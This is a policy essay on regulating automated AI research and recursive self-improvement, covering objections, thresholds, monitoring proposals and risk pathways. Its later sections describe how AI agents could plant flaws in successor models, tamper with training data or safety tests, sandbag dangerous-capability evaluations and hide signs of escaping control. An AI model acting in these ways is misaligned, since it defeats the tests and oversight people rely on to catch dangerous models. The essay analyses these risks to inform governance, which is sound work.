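Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for small developers. If cheaper training let many companies build models that could help with a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss most of them. The two still think the largest developers would need rules of their own, because the most advanced models would bring new dangers first. To address the risk from smaller developers, they recommend spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

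## The case against any special rule

Some critics would rather governments focus on protecting power grids and hospitals from attack, which they could do without any rule about AI research. The critics object that the danger is speculative, that a special rule would cover a lot of harmless or useful work, and that talk of AI building AI mainly helps companies attract investors. Few of them oppose every possible rule, and a good argument against a ban may not count against a duty to report.

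### Nobody has seen the dangerous step

Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* predicted that anyone who raised recursive self-improvement in Washington or Westminster would probably hear chuckles and jokes about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Researchers have stronger reasons for doubt.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a general case for scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but reject the idea that it is like a separate species. They expect its effects to arrive slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Narayanan doesn't think recursive self-improvement would be an exception, according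 to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

When Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development, Narayanan objected that people were skipping several steps. A company can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, and automate tasks without automating the whole process. Even automating the whole process might not speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion.

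He cites software as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. He writes that many companies have since reached that point but still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way. People can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, but they keep the work between the tasks, which is essential and hard to specify.

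Salvaggio questions the "self" in recursive self-improvement. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from training in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of writing that led to correct answers. The program replaces a human judge, but someone has to decide what it should check. On this account, "self-improvement" is a poor name for a company improving its model with tests that people chose.

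Salvaggio also doubts that the loop would work if people left it alone. He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. Agents running on copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, and he thinks they would need more varied input to keep improving, though he doesn't claim that such input is impossible to provide.

The record so far fits these doubts fairly well. Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, told the Associated Press that years of attempts to have AI systems train new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, the Los Angeles Times reports. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* adds that people invented the techniques that made models much more useful, such as letting them look things up, use other software and reason before they answer.

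### An experiment with two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. Narayanan is part of the study's core team. The team took research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to graphics processors and the internet. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

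The agents did all the engineering without human help. But the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, much like the original researchers' early ideas. When small tests went badly, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of trying a different approach. They also asked AI reviewers for feedback, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance through dozens of revisions. Even so, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all its money in just over two days and failed in many of the same ways.

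Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and one grader belonged to the core team. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of that team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

The results also give sceptics reason for caution. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 people surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. OpenAI has since released stronger models. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the writer Ramez Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

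Narayanan accepts that AI companies might soon overcome the agents' lack of creativity, so his argument doesn't depend on it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the agents are already much closer to the big leaps that Thickstun found missing. He told the Associated Press that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works so much faster than people.

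Salvaggio's criticism of the name also gives little reason to think the danger is smaller. An agent could plant a flaw in the next model even if people had chosen every test, and a company could lose track of its own research without any "self" improving itself. The objection is right that this danger is still hypothetical, but that doesn't show it won't happen.

### A rule could catch too much

The second objection applies even if the danger is real. A rule written for a few companies' most advanced research could also cover coding assistants, software that automatically tests training settings, university projects and AI safety research.

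Kirgis and colleagues list several small projects that a broad rule might cover. In one, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents repeatedly change the training code of a small language model and keep the changes that work, using a single graphics processor. In another, the start-up Weco had an AI system improve the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop, and announced the result as "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement". A ban on anything described as recursive self-improvement would cover Weco's project, even though the project doesn't build a frontier model.

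A special rule could restrict research like the experiment with the NeurIPS questions, because it involved giving agents money and computing power to do AI research. If that required a licence, the university researchers best placed to test companies' claims would need permission to test them.

As a safeguard that no law required, Anthropic limited the ability of its Fable 5 model to do frontier AI research. As a result, Kirgis and colleagues, who were independently measuring automated research, couldn't test the company's strongest model. A law requiring such limits would need an exception for outside testers, or regulators would rely even more on the companies' own figures.

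Safety research is harder to exempt, because much of it uses the same methods as other AI research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Anthropic's agents ran training experiments for safety research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A ban on automated experiments would have stopped that work, and an exemption for safety research would encourage companies to label other projects as safety research.

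A rule could also help the largest companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Limits on the models that companies sell could favor large developers even more, because they could still use unrestricted versions for their own research while smaller rivals had only the restricted ones. Daily AI News' *Lossy self-improvement*, which describes self-improvement as real but predicts no sudden take-off, already describes two or three companies as consolidating into an oligopoly.

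Open models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a further problem. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that governments can't keep a capability out of circulation for long without also restricting these models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. They fear that each restriction would lead to another, and ask supporters of restrictions whether they would go as far as requiring approval for every new model or limiting where AI researchers can travel.

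Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and so needs an unusually strong justification:

- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

They were writing about misuse, where limits on developers restrict toolmakers because of other people's crimes. This part of their argument is weaker for automated research inside a company, because the developer is also the user and would be responsible for much of the harm. The first sign still applies, and the third depends on how the government acts.

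President Trump made a broader objection in September, warning that new rules would drive American companies into oblivion while China raced ahead, according to *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times. A long pause might well shrink American companies' lead, but filing a report seems much less likely to do so.

The usual way to keep such a rule from being too broad is to cover only the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties do. That would exempt universities, start-ups and most users of coding assistants, but it would still cover safety research at the largest companies. The rule would therefore also have to distinguish between using AI in research and letting AI run it.

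### A claim that helps to sell shares

The third objection is that a special rule could help AI companies attract investors. A company whose AI will soon build better AI sounds like it could pull permanently ahead of its rivals, which appeals to investors. If a government listed automated research as a catastrophic risk, it would seem to confirm that the technology was as powerful as its sellers claimed.

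Anthropic's stock market listing shows why critics are suspicious. Hyperdimensional quotes an amended filing in which the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. A few days later, on 5 November, METR published its assessment. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the definition. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above an earlier range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the offering the largest in history. Salvaggio reports that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

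Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment. Readers can't check the material that did most to support METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted it. Noahpinion notes that METR relied on Anthropic's own index of capability instead of the better-known public one, which leaves outsiders guessing about a lot. Some of the doubters work for Anthropic's competitors. Hyperdimensional mentions one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. They have relevant expertise, but also an interest in playing down a rival's result.

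American securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, including leaving out important risks. A company that is about to list therefore has a legal reason to disclose such a milestone as well as a commercial reason to boast about it, so the timing doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

Other companies' claims give better grounds for suspicion. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it told potential customers that the model had helped to train a smaller one and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues could find no mention of this in the 81-page system card, OpenAI's main report on the model's safety and abilities.

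In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the work was new or how often people had stepped in.

### Insiders and outsiders who share the concern

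Hype can't explain all of the concern. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. The Hindustan Times column also reports that Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction by the end of the decade at more than 10%. An employee who wanted to raise the value of his shares might exaggerate a product's power, but he would be unlikely to resign publicly and call the product reckless.

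Hubinger still has a stake in Anthropic's reputation, so people outside the companies are more useful sources. Aguirre, a physics professor who also leads an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called full automation of AI research probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". His campaigning role gives him a different interest.

Narayanan has neither motive. He has spent years arguing that AI companies oversell their products, and he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely. But he warns that people could lose control if AI ran the whole research process without them, and says the human bottleneck is essential to keeping control.

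*Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, considers whether self-interest motivated Anthropic's call in June for an option to slow or pause AI development. Any market leader might like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. But the article concludes that Anthropic's leaders seem sincere, since they have worried about dangerous AI for years.

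Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either, because people can be right or wrong whatever their motives. Suppose a lift company tells a landlord that his cables are worn and offers to replace them. The landlord should send his own inspector rather than take the company's word for it or assume the cables are sound because the company wants the work. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take a similar view in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They think AI leaders may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow down, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

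Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to the Hindustan Times column. His accusation goes well beyond the evidence about motives, which shows only that companies gain from some of these claims.

### Bans, thresholds and reports

All three objections count against a broad ban on using AI to improve AI. It would immediately stop useful work to prevent a harm that nobody has seen, based partly on companies' claims about themselves. A narrow ban on running the whole process without people is much easier to defend. If the sceptics are right that full automation is far off, the ban will restrict very little work in the meantime. Narayanan calls this closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing power or harm, so his position is closer to Khanna's stated aim than to the view that no special rule is needed.

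The first objection is the main one against thresholds, and it applies only to low ones. A company would reach a threshold set at full automation only if the sceptics turned out to be wrong. But Anthropic says it has already met a threshold set at a doubling of progress, and Narayanan's argument suggests that this may not signal any sudden danger. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, summarises an earlier essay as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If that is right, any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though it can still be binding, as a speed limit is.

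The hype objection also applies to thresholds when companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed them, because they can use the result as publicity. Letting an independent assessor with access to the full evidence decide would solve most of this problem.

That the risk is speculative and that a rule would cover too many people are both weak objections to a duty to report. Uncertainty about how far automation has gone is a reason to ask for figures, and a size threshold would exempt a doctoral student from filing them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list transparency and auditing among the measures that they and people with more alarming forecasts agree on.

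Hype is a more serious problem. If companies chose their own measures and published the results, a reporting duty would make their marketing look official. That is a reason for common measures and outside checks, with sensitive details going to a regulator instead of the public. Under such a duty, OpenAI might have had to document the weeks that GPT-5.6 Sol supposedly saved its researchers, instead of mentioning them only at the launch.

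## The case for monitoring now and deciding later

A duty to report faces weaker objections than any other possible rule, and the fourth position starts from that point. Its supporters want governments to gather evidence, hire experts and plan for several outcomes now, and to decide whether to create a full regulatory category when they know more.

### A letter from inside the companies

The best-known call for preparation is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from the AI companies' own staff. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the staff's explanation that nobody has that option yet because competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone,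 and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. That may help explain the breadth of support. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories came from every leading American AI company, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter from their official accounts. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Either a grant for research on monitoring chips or a treaty would fit the request.

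### Testing the letter's claims

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress examined the letter in August and found that it depends on three claims, none of which the signatories had defended in any detail.

**AI companies are close to fully automating AI research.** This claim has the most evidence behind it. In a long-running experiment at Anthropic, the company's models now clearly outperform people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both have the same amount of time. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear in August whether automation was speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested it was, but independent ones from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent change.

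Fist and colleagues found it plausible that automating AI research would pose serious risks, though they found this hard to measure. They used Anthropic's Mythos model, which was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models, as a reference point. In the scenarios that worry them most, jumps at least that large come every week or even every day.

**Whether "pacing" automated research is a good response depends on what pacing means.** Slower progress could delay new medicines, but a limit that only prevented daily jumps would still allow much faster progress than today's. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a later summary, Fist, Khan and colleagues said they weren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

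They therefore recommend preparing to slow automated research but don't argue that its current level justifies doing so.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Fist and colleagues want thresholds for risky automated research, which amount to an "if-then" form of pacing. Only a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power elsewhere, such as into safety research or into running existing models for hospitals and factories.

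In the meantime, they would take only measures that meet five criteria:

- The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
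- It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

One measure they think passes is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI could then place staff inside AI companies and draw up guidelines for a sudden acceleration. The extra expertise would help with cyber and biological risks even if the acceleration never came.

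Researchers are also developing ways to check what a data centre is doing without seeing its secrets. Training a model usually draws more power than running one, with large coordinated peaks, so a power meter could help to tell them apart. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work, much as tax authorities audit a few returns. Companies might find ways to disguise their work. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are developing such checks. Without these methods, Fist and colleagues warn, an international agreement might have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down.

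### Speed thresholds and harm thresholds

A conditional plan needs a condition. Fist and colleagues give examples of two kinds, though they don't endorse any particular one.

A speed threshold depends on how fast AI is improving. It might apply when new models improve at reasoning by more than a set amount within a given time. A harm threshold depends on a particular danger, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or designing a biological weapon that someone could make with cheap commercial equipment. It could also be a set amount of damage from misaligned AI systems.

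Speed thresholds can give earlier warning, but it is harder to tell when they have been crossed. If the government had set one at twice the earlier rate of progress, officials couldn't have said whether Anthropic had crossed it, because METR's estimate for the company was just below that rate, with a margin of error that reached well to either side. It is easier to tell whether a model can break a given form of encryption, but by the time a test shows that it can, the dangerous ability already exists.

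Choosing between a speed threshold and a harm threshold is close to choosing between a distinct category and the existing risk domains. A speed threshold would apply to automated research even if nobody could yet name the harm it would cause, while a harm threshold would work much like a cyber or biological rule. Fist and colleagues leave both options open, so their plan postpones that part of the dispute.

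### Planning without a forecast

Dean Ball had reached a similar position in a two-part essay in February 2026. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he wrote that "the most salient fact for policymakers is the uncertainty itself." In the mildest future he considered, automation would bring noticeably better models every one or two months, instead of every three or four. In the most extreme, it would lead to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He thought both were possible and something in between was most likely.

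Ball opposed safety standards for the time being, partly because he doubted that officials could write good ones. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards were technically possible and which were worth having, so a standard written too soon might require the wrong thing.

He has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), so he now has a stake in the outcome. Writing in a personal capacity in November, he supported requiring the largest AI companies to let outside evaluators into their development teams and to disclose worrying incidents, even those that did no material damage.

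The October RAND paper by Sarma and colleagues also doesn't rely on a single forecast. It sorts the activities that could contribute to recursive self-improvement into a taxonomy and proposes policies meant to work well across a range of plausible futures. Better security for research agents would probably qualify, because it is worthwhile even if progress doesn't speed up. Requiring a licence for every automated experiment probably wouldn't, because it would cost a great deal even if the danger never came.

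### The costs of acting early and acting late

Suppose, for illustration, that automated research has a 20% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100 units unless a rule prevents it. Adopting a binding rule today means a loss of 10 units of research, with no benefit if the danger never arrives. Monitoring means a loss of 1 unit.

If the early rule always works, its expected loss is 8 units, from the 80% chance of wasting 10. If it fails half the time, there is also a 10% chance of the disaster, which raises the total to 18 units. The expected loss from waiting is 1 unit for monitoring plus 20 units times the chance that the later rule comes too late.

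| Chance that the later rule comes too late | Cost of waiting | Cost of an early rule that works | Cost of an early rule that fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 35% | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| 85% | 18 | 8 | 18 |

Waiting is better than a reliable early rule only if the chance of being late is below 35%. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, that threshold drops to 3.5%. But higher stakes also make an unreliable early rule look much worse. For a large enough disaster, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the early rule is more likely to fail than the later one is to come too late.

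Ball's doubts about officials suggest that an early rule could easily fail. He thought the odds were high that government standards would make safety and security practices worse.

But the chance of being late isn't small either. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 15 to 30% this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The doubling showed up clearly only in results that included Anthropic's unreleased models, so a government that had monitored only public models could easily have missed it. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

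Waiting can also lead to bad rules. Fist and colleagues expect voters to demand action if serious risks appear, and fear that politicians without a plan will adopt a crude measure, such as banning new data centres. A ban would slow AI research but also deprive hospitals and businesses of computing power. By August, fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres, and New York had paused permits for the largest ones.

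### What evidence would change the decision

Some findings would make a separate category more attractive, and others would make it less so:

- **Where new ideas come from.** If most improvements came from AI systems' own ideas, full automation would be much closer. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody in the industry systematically reports this, or how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs.
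- **Who sets the goals.** In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more of it, as iron tools did, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and builds its own successor. He sees ample evidence of the weak kind at AI companies and almost none of the strong kind. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express.
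- **Why progress is speeding up.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Ball replies that companies have also enormously increased the computing power they use to run models, which do much of the research. If he is right, a shortage of chips or money could slow the acceleration.
- **Whether oversight keeps up.** Tests with planted flaws, like those that Pistillo and colleagues propose, could show how much reviewers and AI monitors miss.

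Governments have no reliable way to get this evidence. CSET says the available information comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would still let developers opt out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made even METR's study harder for others to check.

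Fist and colleagues want companies to publish detailed figures on their automated research voluntarily, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. This is a weakness in their plan, because a company approaching a threshold would have the most reason to stop publishing. Monitoring meant to guide a later decision probably has to be compulsory, even if only a regulator sees the results.

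### Who could act on a threshold?

A threshold doesn't protect anyone if nobody has the authority to act when a company crosses it. A few days before METR published its findings in November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After the findings came out, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already, as thezvi reports. Anthropic has since confirmed that it met the threshold. No American official had clear legal power to slow the company's research on those grounds, or a duty to consider doing so.

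The institute's plan doesn't fully solve this problem. Crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources, and Fist and colleagues don't ask the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is starting a project on controls for self-improving AI, says there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely, coordinate or pause.

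Fist and colleagues reply that building a trusted public authority is part of the preparation, and that managing very rapid progress "will be impossible" without one. But a bigger budget and more experts won't give CAISI the power to issue orders.

The government already has some power to restrict AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. These measures restricted who could use the models but didn't stop the companies from using them in their own research.

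The companies could also agree on limits among themselves. In an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, state lawmakers asked them to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The lawmakers didn't see it as a replacement for government action. The difficulty is that all the companies might be safer if they slowed down together, but each could gain by carrying on while the others slowed (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

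A stronger reply is that Congress could grant the authority before anyone needs it. A law could set the threshold, name the official in charge and list what that official may order, without affecting companies that stay below the threshold. In the example above, this would reduce the chance of acting too late without imposing all the burdens of an early rule. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work roughly this way, but they can be issued only when a catastrophe is imminent. To base such orders on automated research instead, Congress would have to settle now many of the questions that supporters of waiting hope to postpone, including how to define the threshold.

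The Center for American Progress proposes a joint select committee, a temporary committee with members from both chambers, as Congress's best chance to act on automated research. In September, House Democrats were already considering a select committee on AI if they won the chamber, which they have since done. But earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps, according to the Hindustan Times article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

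Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, instead proposes a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector, like those set up after the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. She also wants the government to require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, rather than wait for the commission to report.

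## Whether any danger remains once the other risk domains are covered

There is a case for regulating automated AI research as a separate category if it could still cause a catastrophe that good rules on biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control would miss, even if governments enforced those rules. Otherwise, a separate category would mostly repeat the others.

"Good" rules for the other risk domains here means realistic ones, since perfect rules would leave no danger by definition. A perfect rule on cyberattacks, for example, would stop every attack, however quickly the attackers' models improved. Real rules depend on tests, monitors and people, and automating AI research could make all of these less reliable.

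### What risk standards call a hazard

Opponents of a separate category say that automated research is a risk factor, not a hazard. International standards define both terms, but not clearly enough to support this argument.

ISO 31000, the general guideline on managing risk, has a companion vocabulary called ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full. It replaced ISO's *Risk management* (2009), better known as Guide 73, which ISO withdrew in November 2023. Four of its terms are relevant:

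- A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things.
- A hazard is a source of potential harm. It can also be a risk source.
- A risk driver is a factor that has a major influence on risk. This is the closest term to "risk factor".
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has dealt with it, and it can include risks that nobody has identified.

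Ziosi and colleagues define hazards more narrowly, as risk sources with a built-in property or condition that can cause harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Other risk sources can cause harm through the way people organise or design things, such as unclear authority over decisions or a badly specified objective. On this account, fast research is not a hazard, because speed alone does not cause harm. But a company has a risk source if nobody there knows who approved an agent's changes to the training code.

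Disaster planners use definitions from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). Its entry *Hazard* includes any human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or serious disruption, which could easily include automated research. But the same entry describes deforestation and sea-level rise as "drivers of hazard and risk rather than hazards in themselves". A companion entry, *Underlying disaster risk drivers* (2017), explains that drivers make people more exposed or vulnerable, or reduce their capacity. Automated research fits this description well if it leaves society less time to prepare.

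Even if the speed-up from automated research is only a driver of other risks, the agents that do the research can be a hazard themselves, because an agent with access to a company's code and training data could do damage directly.

Whether any danger appears to remain depends heavily on where the analyst starts, as Chin (2025) shows in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin traces six risks from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. For cyber risk, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. Chin calls such abilities hazards because people can use them for good or ill, but admits that the line between hazards and other risk sources is partly subjective. Research ability can also be used for good or ill, yet none of the six pathways treats it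 as the hazard. It appears only as a warning sign that developers should stop before they build a superintelligent model.

The choice of label doesn't determine how to respond either. In the ISO vocabulary, the options for dealing with a risk include removing its source and giving up the activity that causes it, and neither is reserved for hazards.

### Six ways automated research could lead to harm

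The table applies the test to six pathways. "Covered" means that a good rule for an existing domain would work about as well whether people or AI systems did the research. "Partly covered" means that the rule addresses the harm, but automated research could bypass the rule. "Uncovered" means that none of the three domains addresses the harm. The ratings are judgements about well-designed rules, and most laws now in force would do worse.

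| Pathway | What a good domain rule would do | What it could miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Test models for dangerous abilities and keep those abilities from attackers | Little, if the tests keep pace with research | Covered |
| Cyberattack | Test models, restrict access and give defenders a head start | Little, on the same condition | Covered |
| Loss of control | Contain models and make sure people can stop them | A gradual handover in which no model escapes | Partly covered |
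| A system corrupting its successors | Test each new model for hidden aims | Tampering with the training data or the tests | Partly covered |
| Concentration of power | Nothing, because no domain includes it | A company or government that keeps far better models for itself | Uncovered |
| Too little time to build defences | Add safeguards to each model separately | The speed at which dangerous abilities arrive | Uncovered |

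Safeguards against biological misuse work the same way whether people or AI designed the model, as the earlier pathogen example showed. They need to start before release, because someone could steal an unreleased model, but the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already asks developers to reduce risks both before and after release.

The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, where defences may also keep up better. But Chan and colleagues note that human procedures may slow the defenders. For example, an AI system might write a security patch in minutes that a hospital takes weeks to install.

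A system that corrupts its successors is a harder case, because the agent that plants a flaw may also write the safety tests meant to find it. To catch the flaw, the company would need a record of which agents worked on the data and the tests, and a check by people or systems that those agents couldn't influence. A loss-of-control rule could require both, but that part of the rule would then be regulating automated research.

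The first two pathways are covered only as long as the fourth is under control. For example, a corrupted model might deliberately do badly on a biology test, which is known as sandbagging. The biological rule would then classify a dangerous model as harmless.

### Does an empty row need a rule on research?

American law does not cover concentration of power, because its definitions of catastrophe require deaths, injuries or property damage. Europe's code is broader, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives potential harms to democratic processes as an example of the wider risks the code includes. Even under the code, a company would have to decide for itself that its lead over everyone else was such a risk.

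But a gap in the existing rules doesn't show that regulating automated research is the right way to fill it. A government could misuse a powerful model to seize more power even if people had done all the research behind it. Chan and colleagues suggest measures that address this misuse more directly, such as requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens the means to detect unlawful uses. Automated research adds the chance of a large, secret lead. Requiring developers to report their internal models' abilities would reveal such a lead, and this requirement could apply to all large developers however they did their research.

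A badly written rule on research could make this danger worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use such a rule to slow down every company except one it favours.

A better argument for a separate rule is that automation could leave society too little time to prepare. A domain rule deals with one model at a time. Automation might make three new kinds of attack possible within one year, when they would otherwise have emerged over six. Even if the first developer put excellent safeguards on its own models, other developers would reach the same abilities later, some with worse safeguards, and society would have to prepare for all three attacks at once. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

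One option Chan and colleagues list is to limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, which would address the pace of progress directly. A rule on biology could slow the arrival of biological abilities, but it would do nothing about a rush of advances across several fields. Governments could also respond without restricting research, by paying for medical countermeasures in advance, so a rule on automated research may not be the only thing that would help. This danger also matters only if progress becomes that fast.

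### How broadly to define loss of control

The results for the third and fourth pathways depend on what "loss of control" includes. Suppose a company's agents do nearly all of its research. As far as anyone can tell, none has escaped or disobeyed an order, but nobody at the company can explain why its newest model passes the safety tests.

Under California's definition, no loss of control has occurred, because no model has evaded its developer and nobody has been hurt. In the document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, the criterion is research ability combined with an ability to avoid detection, so the company would have to test for deception and might find none. The EU code's description includes models that create or improve other models on their own, so under it the company would have to treat how it does research as part of the risk.

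Chin divides loss of control into sudden and gradual versions. In the sudden version, a model becomes superintelligent through rapid self-improvement and acts before anyone can stop it. In the gradual version, AI systems take over so much work that people can no longer earn a living, and people lose their autonomy without any single model taking it from them.

The sudden and gradual versions call for very different remedies. For the sudden version, Chin looks mainly to the development stage, where a company might have to halt as its models approached dangerous levels of automated research. The gradual version starts from generally capable AI, which most people want, so its remedies come later, in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their incomes. A regulator responsible for "loss of control" in both senses would have to oversee research laboratories and also deal with lost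 household income.

How much a separate rule would add depends on how loss of control is defined. A narrow definition leaves a lot for the rule to cover, but under a very broad one, handing the research over to AI already counts as losing control, so nothing is left. The company's duties could be the same either way. It might have to keep records of what its agents did, test whether reviewers catch planted flaws, and ensure that someone can stop the work. Part of the dispute is therefore about which risk category these duties belong in.

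The choice of category still affects when a company's duties begin. If automated AI research were regulated under loss of control, the duties would probably begin only after the company found some sign that its models might escape human direction, and a corrupted model could hide the signs. A separate category could impose the duties once AI systems did a certain share of the research, even if no one had seen a problem.

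### When automation weakens the controls

Some invented numbers show why the quality of the controls matters so much. Suppose that biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control together carry a 0.6% chance of catastrophe each year if nobody does anything about them. Controls such as access limits, monitoring and containment remove 90% of that risk. The residual risk is what the controls fail to remove:

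residual risk = underlying risk × (1 − share removed by controls)

Here that is 0.6% × 0.1, or 0.06% a year. Automated research could change the underlying risk, the controls or both.

| Situation | Underlying yearly risk | Share removed by controls | Residual yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.6% | 90% | 0.06% |
| Underlying risk triples | 1.8% | 90% | 0.18% |
| Controls weaken | 0.6% | 60% | 0.24% |
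| Both happen | 1.8% | 60% | 0.72% |
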